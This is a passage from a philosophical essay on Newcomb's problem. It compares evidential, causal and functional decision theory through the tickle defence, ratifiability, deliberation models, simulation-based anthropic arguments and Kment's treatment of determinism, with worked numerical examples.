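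1. Something about the agent causes both the forecast and her act, or the predictor could not forecast so well.
2. If she is rational, this common cause influences her act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
3. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. So she already has whatever evidence her act would give her about the common cause, and therefore about the forecast.
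5. The probability of a full box is then the same given either act, and EDT recommends two-boxing.

Jeffrey's 1981 version does not rely on the common cause. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. When she begins to deliberate, her choice may be evidence about the box, but by the end she knows the beliefs and desires she will act on, and her choice gives her no further evidence.

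The defence also does not require an agent's actions always to match her choices. Armendt's *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the defence's premises and allows that a rational agent's choices may not perfectly determine her actions.

A predictor who reads principles makes the argument much easier to defend. The agent doesn't need a complete knowledge of her beliefs and desires, and it doesn't matter what else moves her. She only has to know what the predictor examined. In the standard case, whether the predictor misreads her is independent of whether she strays, so

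P(box full | principle and act) = P(box full | principle)

If she knows her principle, this equation is all that EDT needs to reach CDT's verdict.

### Does the decision still look best once she has made it?

Jeffrey also proposed a test that applies to agents with less self-knowledge. An option is ratifiable if, on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it, no alternative has a higher expected value. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's own summary: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives the test a precise form. Let the value of doing b, supposing that one will do a, be

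U(b | a) = Σₖ P(K | a) · u(b, K)

Each K describes how things stand outside the agent's influence. Option a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every alternative b. (The form of CDT in Schwarz's betting example uses the same test.)

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing passes the test, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whichever act the agent supposes she will choose.

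This route to two-boxing is not purely evidential. As Skyrms points out, the test requires the agent to separate her acts from the states they don't influence, which takes a causal judgement. Once she has made that judgement, it is simpler to calculate causal expected value directly.

Some problems have no ratifiable option. In the story Death in Damascus, Death predicts very reliably whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will wait for him in the predicted city. Whichever city the man supposes he will go to, the other looks safer.

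Jeffrey lost confidence in the test because of a case from Bas van Fraassen. Two similar prisoners each decide whether to confess, but something might stop either from carrying out his decision, and whatever stops one is likely to stop the other. Even once a prisoner knows his own decision, his act is therefore still evidence about the other's act. Confessing is no longer ratifiable, although Jeffrey still thought it the right choice. Sobel finds the case implausible, because a stroke or a drug is unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. A similar case with a predictor is easier to believe. A predictor that examined the agent's brain might have detected both which principle she had adopted and that she was likely to stray from it.

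### An agent who is not quite certain

Suppose that the agent has reached the boxes but isn't sure which principle she adopted. Let c be her credence that she holds "take one box". The predictor read her principle with r = 0.99, she acts on her principle with f = 0.95, and her act bears on the prediction only through the principle. By Bayes' rule, her credence that she holds "take one box" should become

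Given that she takes one box: cf / (cf + (1 − c)(1 − f))

Given that she takes both: c(1 − f) / (c(1 − f) + (1 − c)f)

If c is 0.5, these come to 0.475/0.5 = 0.95 and 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. The box is full with probability 0.99 if she holds "take one box" and 0.01 if she holds "take both". The probability of a full box is therefore

Given that she takes one box: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941

Given that she takes both: 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.059

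One-boxing is worth $941,000 and two-boxing $59,000 + $1,000 = $60,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. The same calculation for higher values of c gives:

| Her credence that she holds "take one box" | Updated credence if she takes one box | Updated credence if she takes both | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | $941,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.8390 | $989,479 | $833,203 |
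| 0.9999 | 0.999995 | 0.9981 | $989,995 | $989,141 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9999995 | 0.9998 | $989,999 | $990,814 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

EDT switches to two-boxing when c passes about 0.99995. At 0.9999, taking both boxes would lower her credence that she holds "take one box" only to 0.9981, but with a million dollars at stake this costs about $1,850 in expected value, which is more than the visible $1,000. (EDT also recommends two-boxing when c is below about 0.00005, because she is then almost certain that she holds "take both".)

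The more faithful she is to her principles, the more certain she has to be of her principle before EDT recommends two-boxing. If f were 0.999, a lapse would surprise her enough to make her doubt her memory, and EDT would recommend one-boxing unless her chance of being wrong about her principle was below about one in a million. If f were 0.5, her act would be no evidence about her principle, and EDT would recommend two-boxing at any value of c.

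An evidential decision theorist may clearly remember writing "take one box" in her diary and still wonder whether she really accepted that principle. A one in ten thousand chance that she didn't is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. So when the predictor responds to an agent's principles, the tickle defence is easy to justify in theory but requires more self-knowledge than most people have.

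### Objections to the tickle defence

David Lewis granted that a fully rational agent who knows her own mind cannot face a Newcomb problem. But he objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who are moved by something besides their beliefs and desires or can't tell how strong these are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich added that an agent might know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. If she doubts that she chooses by maximizing expected value, her choice may still be evidence about the prediction.

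Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is also demanding, since it requires credences about every relevant causal relationship. He concludes that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. This is a reasonable way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help someone who must choose now and is 99 per cent sure of her principle.

Both objections are weaker when the predictor reads only the adopted principle. If the agent is certain which principle she adopted, it doesn't matter that she doesn't understand why she sometimes departs from it, because the predictor didn't examine those reasons. The objections are as strong as before if the predictor may have examined more than the principle.

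Suppose she is certain that she adopted "take one box", but thinks there is a probability λ that the predictor read the rule she will actually follow, lapses included. Both methods are 99 per cent accurate, and which one the predictor used tells her nothing about whether she will stray. The probability of a full box is 0.99 if she takes one box. If she takes both, it is

0.99(1 − λ) + 0.01λ = 0.99 − 0.98λ

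EDT recommends one-boxing when the difference, 0.98λ, is more than 0.001, so λ only has to be slightly above one in a thousand. The tickle defence can therefore fail when the predictor knows only a little more about the agent than she knows about herself.

Sobel argues that the defence doesn't make the theories agree in general, even if deliberation removes the evidence that acts give about states. In his Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that a signal flashes on the screen, too briefly for him to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to buy some if and only if the signal influences him. According to CDT, he should stay in his seat. EDT favours going, because going would be excellent evidence that there is popcorn. The more he expects to go, the more confident he becomes that there is popcorn, and he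 may end up certain of both. Going is even his only ratifiable option. This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box, so it doesn't matter which belief about the box the agent ends up with.

*Egan and Agents* makes another proposal, which doesn't depend on self-knowledge. It discusses Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover who knows that a state preceding migraine causes both a craving for chocolate and the headache. Going without chocolate would be good news, but it wouldn't prevent the headache. Where EDT would mislead an agent in this way, the paper proposes that she calculate with fictional credences, giving the harmful state the same probability whether or not she eats the chocolate. If she likewise gave a full box the same probability whether she took one box or two, two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more. But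 she has to know that the state is causally independent of her choice before she can apply the proposal, so the proposal brings into EDT the kind of causal judgement that Jeffrey hoped to do without.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey describe what an agent knows when she has finished deliberating, but they don't show that deliberation will give her that knowledge. Huttegger begins with an earlier model by Skyrms in which it may not. The agent starts with some credence that she will take both boxes. This credence rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value, falls while one-boxing does, and stays the same when they are equal. Skyrms also assumes that the gap between P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

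If she starts undecided, the gap is large and EDT favours one-boxing, so she becomes more confident that she will one-box, which shrinks the gap. With the usual payoffs, the two options are worth the same when the gap reaches 0.001. If it shrank further, two-boxing would look better and she would move back, so she stops just short of certainty that she will one-box. An agent who starts nearly certain that she will two-box becomes completely certain of it. EDT and CDT agree about the second agent but not about the first, who never rules out one-boxing.

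Huttegger keeps the rule for how the agent's credence in two-boxing changes but drops the assumption that ties the gap between the two conditional probabilities to her certainty. Instead, these probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation, as she learns more about her own attitudes, and stay equal once they meet. An agent who initially thinks that the probability of a full box is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing may first lean towards one-boxing. But the gap keeps closing even when the options are worth the same. Once it falls below 0.001, she starts to move towards two-boxing, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

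He argues that she has no reason to stop thinking just because the options are tied. Her act is still evidence about the box then, so further thought might tell her something relevant, and even a slight narrowing of the gap would move her further towards two-boxing.

Her final belief about the money depends on further assumptions. If the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1, she ends up thinking the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, which Huttegger regards as an artefact of that assumption. In another version, once she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, she also becomes certain that the opaque box is empty. In the standard case, an agent who knows that she adopted "take one box" takes both boxes and is 99 per cent confident of finding the million.

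The model shows that EDT and CDT can agree in Newcomb's problem without any change to how EDT evaluates an act. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the conditional probabilities converge, and Huttegger doesn't claim that they always will. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing new information. Or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, so that some of the evidence is unavailable to her. If the conditional probabilities remain far apart, she may one-box.

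Huttegger connects these failures with a lack of what he calls integrity. An agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. If she has considered all three and thinks her act would still be evidence about what is in the box, she must believe that something else is influencing her. EDT and CDT therefore disagree only when she expects not to be fully effective as an agent. A CDT agent could be in the same position and would still take both boxes, although Huttegger remarks that she might be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

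An agent with f = 0.95 may lack integrity in this sense, because whatever makes her stray from her principle need not be a reason she accepts. This matters if the predictor could foresee her lapses, but not if it read only her adopted principle and she knows what that principle was.

Huttegger's result is also limited to Newcomb's problem. Skyrms proves that no coherent model in which conditional probabilities change continuously can make EDT and CDT agree in every decision problem and from every starting point. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) extends Huttegger's framework to the two-city case.

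### Has someone who is still deliberating settled her principle?

In the example with c = 0.5, the agent's principle is fixed and she acts on it 95 per cent of the time. But an agent who works out EDT's advice at the boxes seems to be reconsidering her principle, and may act on the calculation instead.

If the predictor read only the principle she adopted last week, changing her mind now can't alter what it read, but it can change what her act is evidence for. Suppose she knows that, apart from random lapses, she will do whatever EDT recommends, whichever principle she adopted. Then her act is no evidence about her principle. With c = 0.5, the probability of a full box is 0.5 given either act, so EDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. It therefore recommends two-boxing, even though she doesn't know which principle she adopted. The earlier advice to one-box was for an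 agent whose old principle would still largely determine what she did.

It is strange to give advice to such an agent. Jeffrey says of the smoker who accepts Fisher's theory that she is less making up her mind than "trying to discover how it is already made up", though he adds that this may be equally true of ordinary deliberation. He came to doubt that Newcomb problems are decisions at all. One of his reasons is that they specify too many probabilities. Suppose that the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, and that the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 given that the box is full. The odds that she will one-box are then

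(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1

Her credence that she will one-box must therefore be exactly 0.5. In a real decision, that credence should change as she makes up her mind.

Joyce (2007) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and that EDT gets them wrong. On Joyce's account, an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are so closely tied to the causes of her act that she can create new evidence by deciding, and this evidence can outweigh the correlations she knew about beforehand. An evidentialist could agree that Newcomb problems are decisions but use the tickle defence to deny that EDT gets them wrong, at least when the agent knows enough about herself.

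Suppose instead that her act settles which principle she holds, because nobody counts as holding "take one box" unless she takes one box. The predictor read this principle with 99 per cent accuracy. Taking one box would now make her certain that she holds "take one box", and taking both would make her certain that she doesn't. In the formulas above, f is 1, and EDT recommends one-boxing, as it usually does, however confident she was beforehand, provided she wasn't certain. If she was already certain that she would take one box, two-boxing has probability zero and EDT can't assign it a value. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing to an agent who knows that she holds "take one box" only if she can hold that principle and still act against it.

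Before the examination, EDT recommends that an agent who can do this adopt "take one box". But she may foresee that she will remember adopting it and that EDT will then recommend taking both. In that case, she seems to be adopting the switching principle instead, and an accurate predictor will probably leave the opaque box empty. She can then expect $11,000, the same as a clear-sighted CDT agent.

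## Can causal decision theory recommend one-boxing once the prediction is made?

On the usual account, CDT can't recommend one-boxing once the prediction is made, because the agent's act can't influence a prediction that has already been made. But several philosophers have tried to justify one-boxing without giving up causal reasoning. If one of them is right, CDT can agree with FDT about which act to choose as well as which principle to adopt.

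### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until he came to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality self-pitying and wrong. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that most writers on Newcomb's problem confuse a decision with the act that carries it out. The usual causal graph has an arrow from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money. It has no arrow between the act and the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Spohn adds a variable for the decision, by which he means the agent's beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to. There are two ways to connect it to the rest:

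- In Eells's version, some unknown factor causes the prediction and also influences the decision, which causes the act. By his metatickle argument, the agent should then take both boxes.
- In Spohn's version, the decision itself causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box therefore helps to fill it, and CDT recommends that decision. When the agent reaches the boxes, she simply carries it out.

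Removing the decision from Spohn's graph leaves an arrow from the act back to the prediction. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow", which reflects the common cause that the smaller graph omits. In the full graph, every arrow is causal and runs forward in time, so he still counts himself a causal decision theorist. When a gene causes both smoking and cancer, he gives the standard causal advice to smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke.

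Spohn finds the toxin puzzle an even better illustration, because the person has to decide in advance. On his account, someone who has really decided intends to keep to the decision and refuses to reconsider it, so she drinks the toxin the next day.

A predictor who reads principles fits this graph well, since replacing the decision with the adopted principle gives the graph of the standard case. But an agent who has only adopted a principle can make a second decision at the boxes. That decision causes her act but not the prediction, so CDT recommends deciding to take both boxes. Spohn avoids this result by making the refusal to reconsider part of the first decision, which makes that decision nearly binding.

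In the usual story, the agent learns about the predictor only when she is standing in front of the boxes, so her decision seems to come too late to affect the prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that the predictor may have observed her steady rationality. Her deliberation then reveals a commitment she already had, just as people who have never thought about polar bears in Africa find, when asked, that they already believed there were none. Spohn admits that "this may be the weak part" of his account.

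The comparison with beliefs shows why the reply is weak, because discovering a commitment is different from making one. If the agent finds that she was already committed to one-boxing, she has evidence that the opaque box contains the money, but her present reasoning didn't help put it there. If she finds that she had no commitment, it is too late for her decision to affect what is in the box. The reply also assumes that rationality commits people to one-boxing, which is the point in dispute. If two-boxers are right, a predictor who sees that she is consistently rational will leave the opaque box empty.

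Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, responds to Spohn with an alternative meant to stay closer to Nozick's story. He adds non-causal knowledge, in the form of "epistemic contours", to an ordinary causal model, and the enlarged model recommends one-boxing. The agent's knowledge that the forecast will match her act seems to be of this kind, since neither the forecast nor the act causes the other.

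A causal theorist will ask which non-causal knowledge may guide a choice. In the smoking gene case, the agent also knows of a correlation. If every known correlation counted, the result would be EDT. It is also unclear what extra knowledge the agent would have when the predictor reads principles. The forecast matches the act because the principle causes both, and an agent who knows her principle has already taken that into account.

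### Might the agent be in a simulation?

Another proposal relies on the agent not knowing whether she is real or simulated. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating her in such detail that the simulated agent has the same thoughts in front of simulated boxes, she can't tell which of the two she is. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, among others, suggested in the 2000s that this uncertainty could give a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how widely the idea applies in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*.

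In their first example, the agent gives each possibility a credence of one half. If she is the simulated agent, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, which makes it worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If she is the real agent, it is worth $1,000 less. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

She doesn't need to be anywhere near this unsure. If s is her credence that she is in the simulation, one-boxing is better when s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000, which means that s only has to exceed 1 in 1,001. (The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. If she cared only about what happens to herself, she might have no reason to enrich somebody else.)

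Here the simulated agent's act is an ordinary cause of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent in the simulation argument influences either the forecast or the real act, without knowing which, whereas an FDT agent treats her choice as settling both.

How confident she should be that she is in a simulation is harder to say when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it simulates her and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random. It is then right 75 per cent of the time. This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once or twice, and she can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" would keep her credence in tails at 1/2 when she finds herself at the boxes, which makes her credence that she is simulated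 1/4. "Thirders" would divide her credence equally among being real after heads, real after tails and simulated after tails, which makes it 1/3. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher by $249,250 for halfers and by about $332,667 for thirders, so the dispute doesn't affect her choice in this case.

### How far does the simulation argument extend?

Predictors and twins can respond to an agent in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues describe her by a policy, which gives the probability that she will choose each act. A dependence function then says how the predictor, or anyone else whose behaviour goes with hers, will behave for each policy she might have. They ask when CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about where she is, permits the policy that is best ex ante. Their main results are as follows:

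- Sometimes a fixed number of simulated acts can reproduce the dependence exactly. This is possible when the function is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. CDT, with a generalized form of thirding, then permits every policy that is best ex ante.
- If the function is merely continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. As the approximations improve, there are policies permitted by CDT that come ever closer to the best ones.
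- If the function is also differentiable, so that small changes in policy have roughly proportional effects, the agent can use a simulation model that is accurate only near the policy she expects to follow. CDT again permits every policy that is best ex ante. The same is true of a more general rule that assigns her beliefs without modelling any simulations.
- If the function can jump, there is a problem in which CDT does not permit the one best policy, whatever reasonable beliefs she has about where she is.

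"Reasonable" sets two conditions here. If an exact copy of the agent may exist, she must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. She must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. The positive results further assume that the simulated agents, and anyone else whose behaviour depends on her policy, make each of their choices independently once their policies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues show that the results can fail without this assumption.

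The positive results don't cover a predictor whose response changes abruptly at a threshold, and a predictor that reads principles could easily respond this way. For example, a perfect predictor might fill the box only if the agent's principle makes her take one box with a probability of at least one half. Her best policy would then be to take one box with a probability of exactly one half, which is worth $1,000,500. At a probability of 0.499, the box would be empty.

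Even where they do apply, the results say only that CDT permits the best policy. Cooper and colleagues count a policy as permitted if it is ratifiable, and several policies can be. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora makes her choice twice, with a drug preventing her from remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

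F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6, otherwise doing the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated would be 6/7. With these beliefs, CDT permits three policies. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 has an expected value of about 2.19, the highest of any policy. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest of any policy. A causal agent who expects to follow any of these three, even the worst, has no reason to depart from it.

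Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for the best policy is also evidential. They compute a policy's value by conditioning on the agent's having it, whether or not the policy causes what is correlated with it. This makes no difference in the standard case, because adopting a principle causes the predictor's reading. But if the forecast came from the agent's DNA, an orthodox causal theorist would prefer a two-boxing policy at any point after her birth. She might therefore see no advantage in having beliefs that lead her to one-box.

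### Does reading a principle give the agent reason to doubt where she is?

If the predictor only reads "take one box" in the agent's diary, it doesn't simulate her. Because she is thinking about what to do and a diary entry can't, she can be certain that she isn't the prediction. CDT therefore still recommends two-boxing.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. Their reason is that whether an agent might be some entity may depend only on how that entity behaves or functions, in which case anything certain to act as she does would count as a copy of her. This is hard to accept when the predictor only reads her principle. A card with "one box" printed on it matches the output of an agent who takes one box, but it has no evidence or beliefs about where it is.

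Cooper and colleagues also recognize that an agent may be able to tell herself apart from something whose behaviour depends on hers. If the twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is, although their choices remain linked. CDT may then fail to permit the best policy. They therefore allow an agent to give some credence to being something that doesn't share her observations. For someone who can see her own shoes, this seems to mean ignoring evidence to reach a better policy.

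The predictor in their paper that comes closest to reading an agent's principles has her source code and calculates the probability of each act without sampling any acts. They consider extending the simulation approach to this case by including the prediction's dependence on these probabilities in the agent's beliefs about what her act would do. They find the resulting advice unintuitive, and it doesn't always permit the best policy.

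In practice, however, an agent may not know how the predictor works. Suppose that with probability z it simulated her at the boxes and based its prediction on the result, and that otherwise it read only her principle. By the thirders' rule, her credence that she is being simulated is z/(1 + z), which exceeds 1 in 1,001 when z is above 1 in 1,000. A causal theorist who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a simulation should take one box. But a predictor that simulates her at the boxes responds to what she would do there, including any lapse from her principle, so the argument works by making her doubt that the predictor responded only to her principle.

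### What if the past determines the act?

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that the agent's act doesn't cause the prediction, but questions how she should use this fact. On his view, she should hold fixed whatever she is certain her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with these facts.

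A bet devised by Ahmed shows why this might matter. An agent is certain that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws together settle everything that happens. She can raise her arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

| | The past and the laws rule out her raising it | They don't rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

She has no influence on which column is true, and raising her arm pays $9 more in each. The dominance principle and standard forms of CDT therefore recommend raising it. But if she raises it, the past and the laws can't have ruled that out, so she is certain to lose $1. If she keeps it down, she is certain to win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep it down, and concludes that the dominance principle is false unless it is restricted further.

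Now suppose that an agent facing Newcomb's problem is certain that the past determines which boxes she will take. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets aside every possibility in which the past makes her take both. In 99 per cent of what remains, weighted by her credences, the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing, by the same reasoning, $11,000. These are EDT's figures. If she is instead certain that the past leaves both acts open, there is nothing to set aside, and Kment's theory gives the same values as CDT. An agent who is unsure should take a weighted average:

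U(A) = w · EDT(A) + (1 − w) · CDT(A)

Here w is her credence that the past determines her act, given that the past leaves option A possible. The EDT value assumes that the past determines her act, and the CDT value assumes that it doesn't.

For example, suppose she is 50 per cent confident that the past determines her act, and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both whether it does or not. If she assumes that one-boxing is possible, she discards half of the cases in which the past determines her act, so w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. By the same reasoning, w is also 1/3 for two-boxing. If the CDT values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, one-boxing is worth about $663,333 overall and two-boxing about $337,667. With the other assumptions unchanged, she should take one box as long as she is more than about 0.2 per cent confident that the past determines her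 act.

Critics object that such views make a tiny difference in belief matter too much. Suppose an agent is certain that the past leaves both acts open but gives one of them a chance of 0.9999. In Kment's example, one-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that the chance is exactly 1, the values change abruptly to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that each option's value depends on how likely the box is to be full given that the option is possible, and this probability changes just as abruptly. This explains the jump, but it is still odd that a choice worth hundreds of thousands of dollars should depend on a difference that she could not detect from any ordinary evidence about herself.

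James Joyce defended the causal verdict on a similar bet in 2016. He argued that if the past determines an agent's act, she doesn't really face a choice, so she should assume when deliberating that it doesn't. Kment answers with another bet, offered to someone who is nearly certain that determinism is true. If she bets on determinism, she wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If she bets against it, she loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility of determinism and bet against it to win a dollar, which is very hard to believe.

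Even if Kment is right, his theory doesn't always recommend one-boxing when the predictor reads principles. On his theory, an agent who is certain that the past determines her act should follow EDT. But if she also knows that she adopted "take one box" and that the predictor read nothing else, EDT recommends two-boxing, by the tickle defence. Kment's theory then agrees with orthodox CDT, whatever she believes about determinism. It can recommend one-boxing only if she is unsure which principle she adopted or what else the predictor learned about her.

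### Does "cause" depend on the agent's standpoint?

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), Huw Price tries to reconcile CDT and EDT by reconsidering what a belief about causation is, using David Lewis's account of chance as a model. Lewis held that someone who knows that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads should normally be 50 per cent confident of heads, and that only something that guides confidence in this way deserves the name "chance". Price proposes that beliefs about causes are tied in the same way to the conditional credences an agent uses when she deliberates. If one-boxing still seems to her to be strong evidence of a full box after considering everything she knows, she should regard it as a way of bringing about a full box, and CDT, applied to that belief, recommends one-boxing.

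Lewis made an exception for people with direct knowledge of how a chance process turns out, for instance from a reliable crystal ball, who should trust that knowledge over the chances. Price argues that this is hard to reconcile with Lewis's two-boxing, because in some problems involving such knowledge the exception amounts to following EDT. Price would say that causation is strange in these cases, and he recommends one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. In more realistic versions, he agrees with causal theorists and thinks evidential theorists should too. The case where a predictor has merely read a principle that the agent remembers adopting seems to be one of the realistic versions, since her act gives her no new evidence about the box.

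Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, develop the argument with an example from Michael Dummett. A man discovers that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. After several months, he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu charge the man tuppence each time he says "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem. An orthodox causal theorist will say that the envelope would have contained no bill anyway, so the man has wasted his tuppence. Dummett answered that in such a strange case we shouldn't trust ordinary reasoning about what would have happened.

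The orthodox reply to Price is that he has changed the meaning of "cause". Price anticipates the charge that his proposal is a "verbal trick", on the grounds that a new label can't make an irrational act rational. Price and Liu respond with a dilemma for the causal theorist. If she identifies causes by a test that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come later than their effects, she has to explain why a rational agent should always respect that test, even in the case of the envelopes. If she instead counts as causes whatever it is rational to use as a means to an end, she can't appeal to causation to settle a dispute about what is rational.

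She can reasonably choose the first option and use the dominance argument and Schwarz's well-informed friend to explain it. This won't persuade Price, but it gives her a reason to care about causes that doesn't rest on a definition. *Decision and foreknowledge* also defends CDT against objections based on crystal balls. It argues that some decisions made with knowledge of the future are no problem for causal theorists, that the others are old problems in a new form, and that a version of CDT survives them all.

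Orthodox causal theorists object that Spohn and the simulation argument change the case. They can recommend one-boxing to an agent whose decision comes before the prediction, or who may be a simulation whose act will produce it. They deny only that this helps an agent who knows that the predictor has already made its prediction and that she is the real person at the boxes. This objection doesn't answer Kment, who keeps both the story and the ordinary meaning of "cause". To resist his argument, causal theorists have to defend the dominance principle for Ahmed's bet and advise the agent to raise her arm, even though she is certain that she will lose a dollar if she does.

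## When does the prediction depend on the choice in the functional theory's sense?

In FDT's sense, the prediction depends on the agent's choice if the predictor would have made a different prediction had her decision function returned a different act. FDT then recommends one-boxing, even though the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. If the prediction would have been the same, FDT holds the contents of the box fixed and recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. The act doesn't have to cause the prediction for this dependence to hold, and a reliable correlation between the two isn't enough.

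### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither calculator influences the other. If the sum had a different answer, both displays would show that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

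A cosmic ray might strike one of the calculators and change its output. That possibility weakens the connection but doesn't remove it. The connection also doesn't require a shared history. If aliens had discovered arithmetic independently and built their own calculator, it would still show 7336. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says the results agree "for logical rather than causal reasons".

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator shows, her note depends on the result of the sum both causally and subjunctively. But if her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

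### Three ways to read a principle

Suppose an agent must choose whether to take one box or both, and a predictor has read her principle with 99 per cent accuracy. Whether she should take one box under FDT depends on how the predictor read her principle.

One predictor applies the agent's principle to the case. The principle takes some working out (it might be "do whatever FDT recommends"), so the predictor goes through the boxes and the payoffs to see what it implies. The agent does the same calculation when she faces the boxes, so she and the predictor are like the two calculators. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing, which it values at $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

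Another predictor reads "take one box" in the agent's diary and infers what she will do. It calculates nothing about the boxes, so FDT's recommendation depends on how the entry got there. If she wrote it last week after working out what she would decide when she reached the boxes, the entry is like the scribe's note. It records a result of the function that is now deciding, and FDT recommends one-boxing. If she copied it from her mother's diary without working anything out, that function had no part in the entry. FDT then holds the prediction fixed and recommends two-boxing, which is worth $991,000 to an agent who remembers what she wrote.

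In the version where she worked it out, she remembers the entry too. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that the entry would have read "take both", although she knows it doesn't. EDT takes her memory as given, so it recommends two-boxing to an agent who is certain of her principle.

A third predictor relies on a trait that is only correlated with the principle. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. Her nationality, like the colour of the calculator, is not part of the computation that produces the output, so FDT recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is.

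MacAskill thinks very few ways of predicting better than chance involve running the agent's decision function. A predictor might go by what the agent has done before, or paint the transparent box green, her favourite colour, and expect her to take it. FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems. Abram Demski, who works on similar theories, suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill answers that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

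That is probably true of many people's first reaction to the puzzle, but they may change their minds when they look more closely at the predictor. A Scot who takes both boxes is still a Scot, so she is as likely to find the million as other Scots are. People who find this persuasive but still want to one-box against a predictor that simulates them have both intuitions that FDT tries to capture.

### Is a principle the same thing as a decision function?

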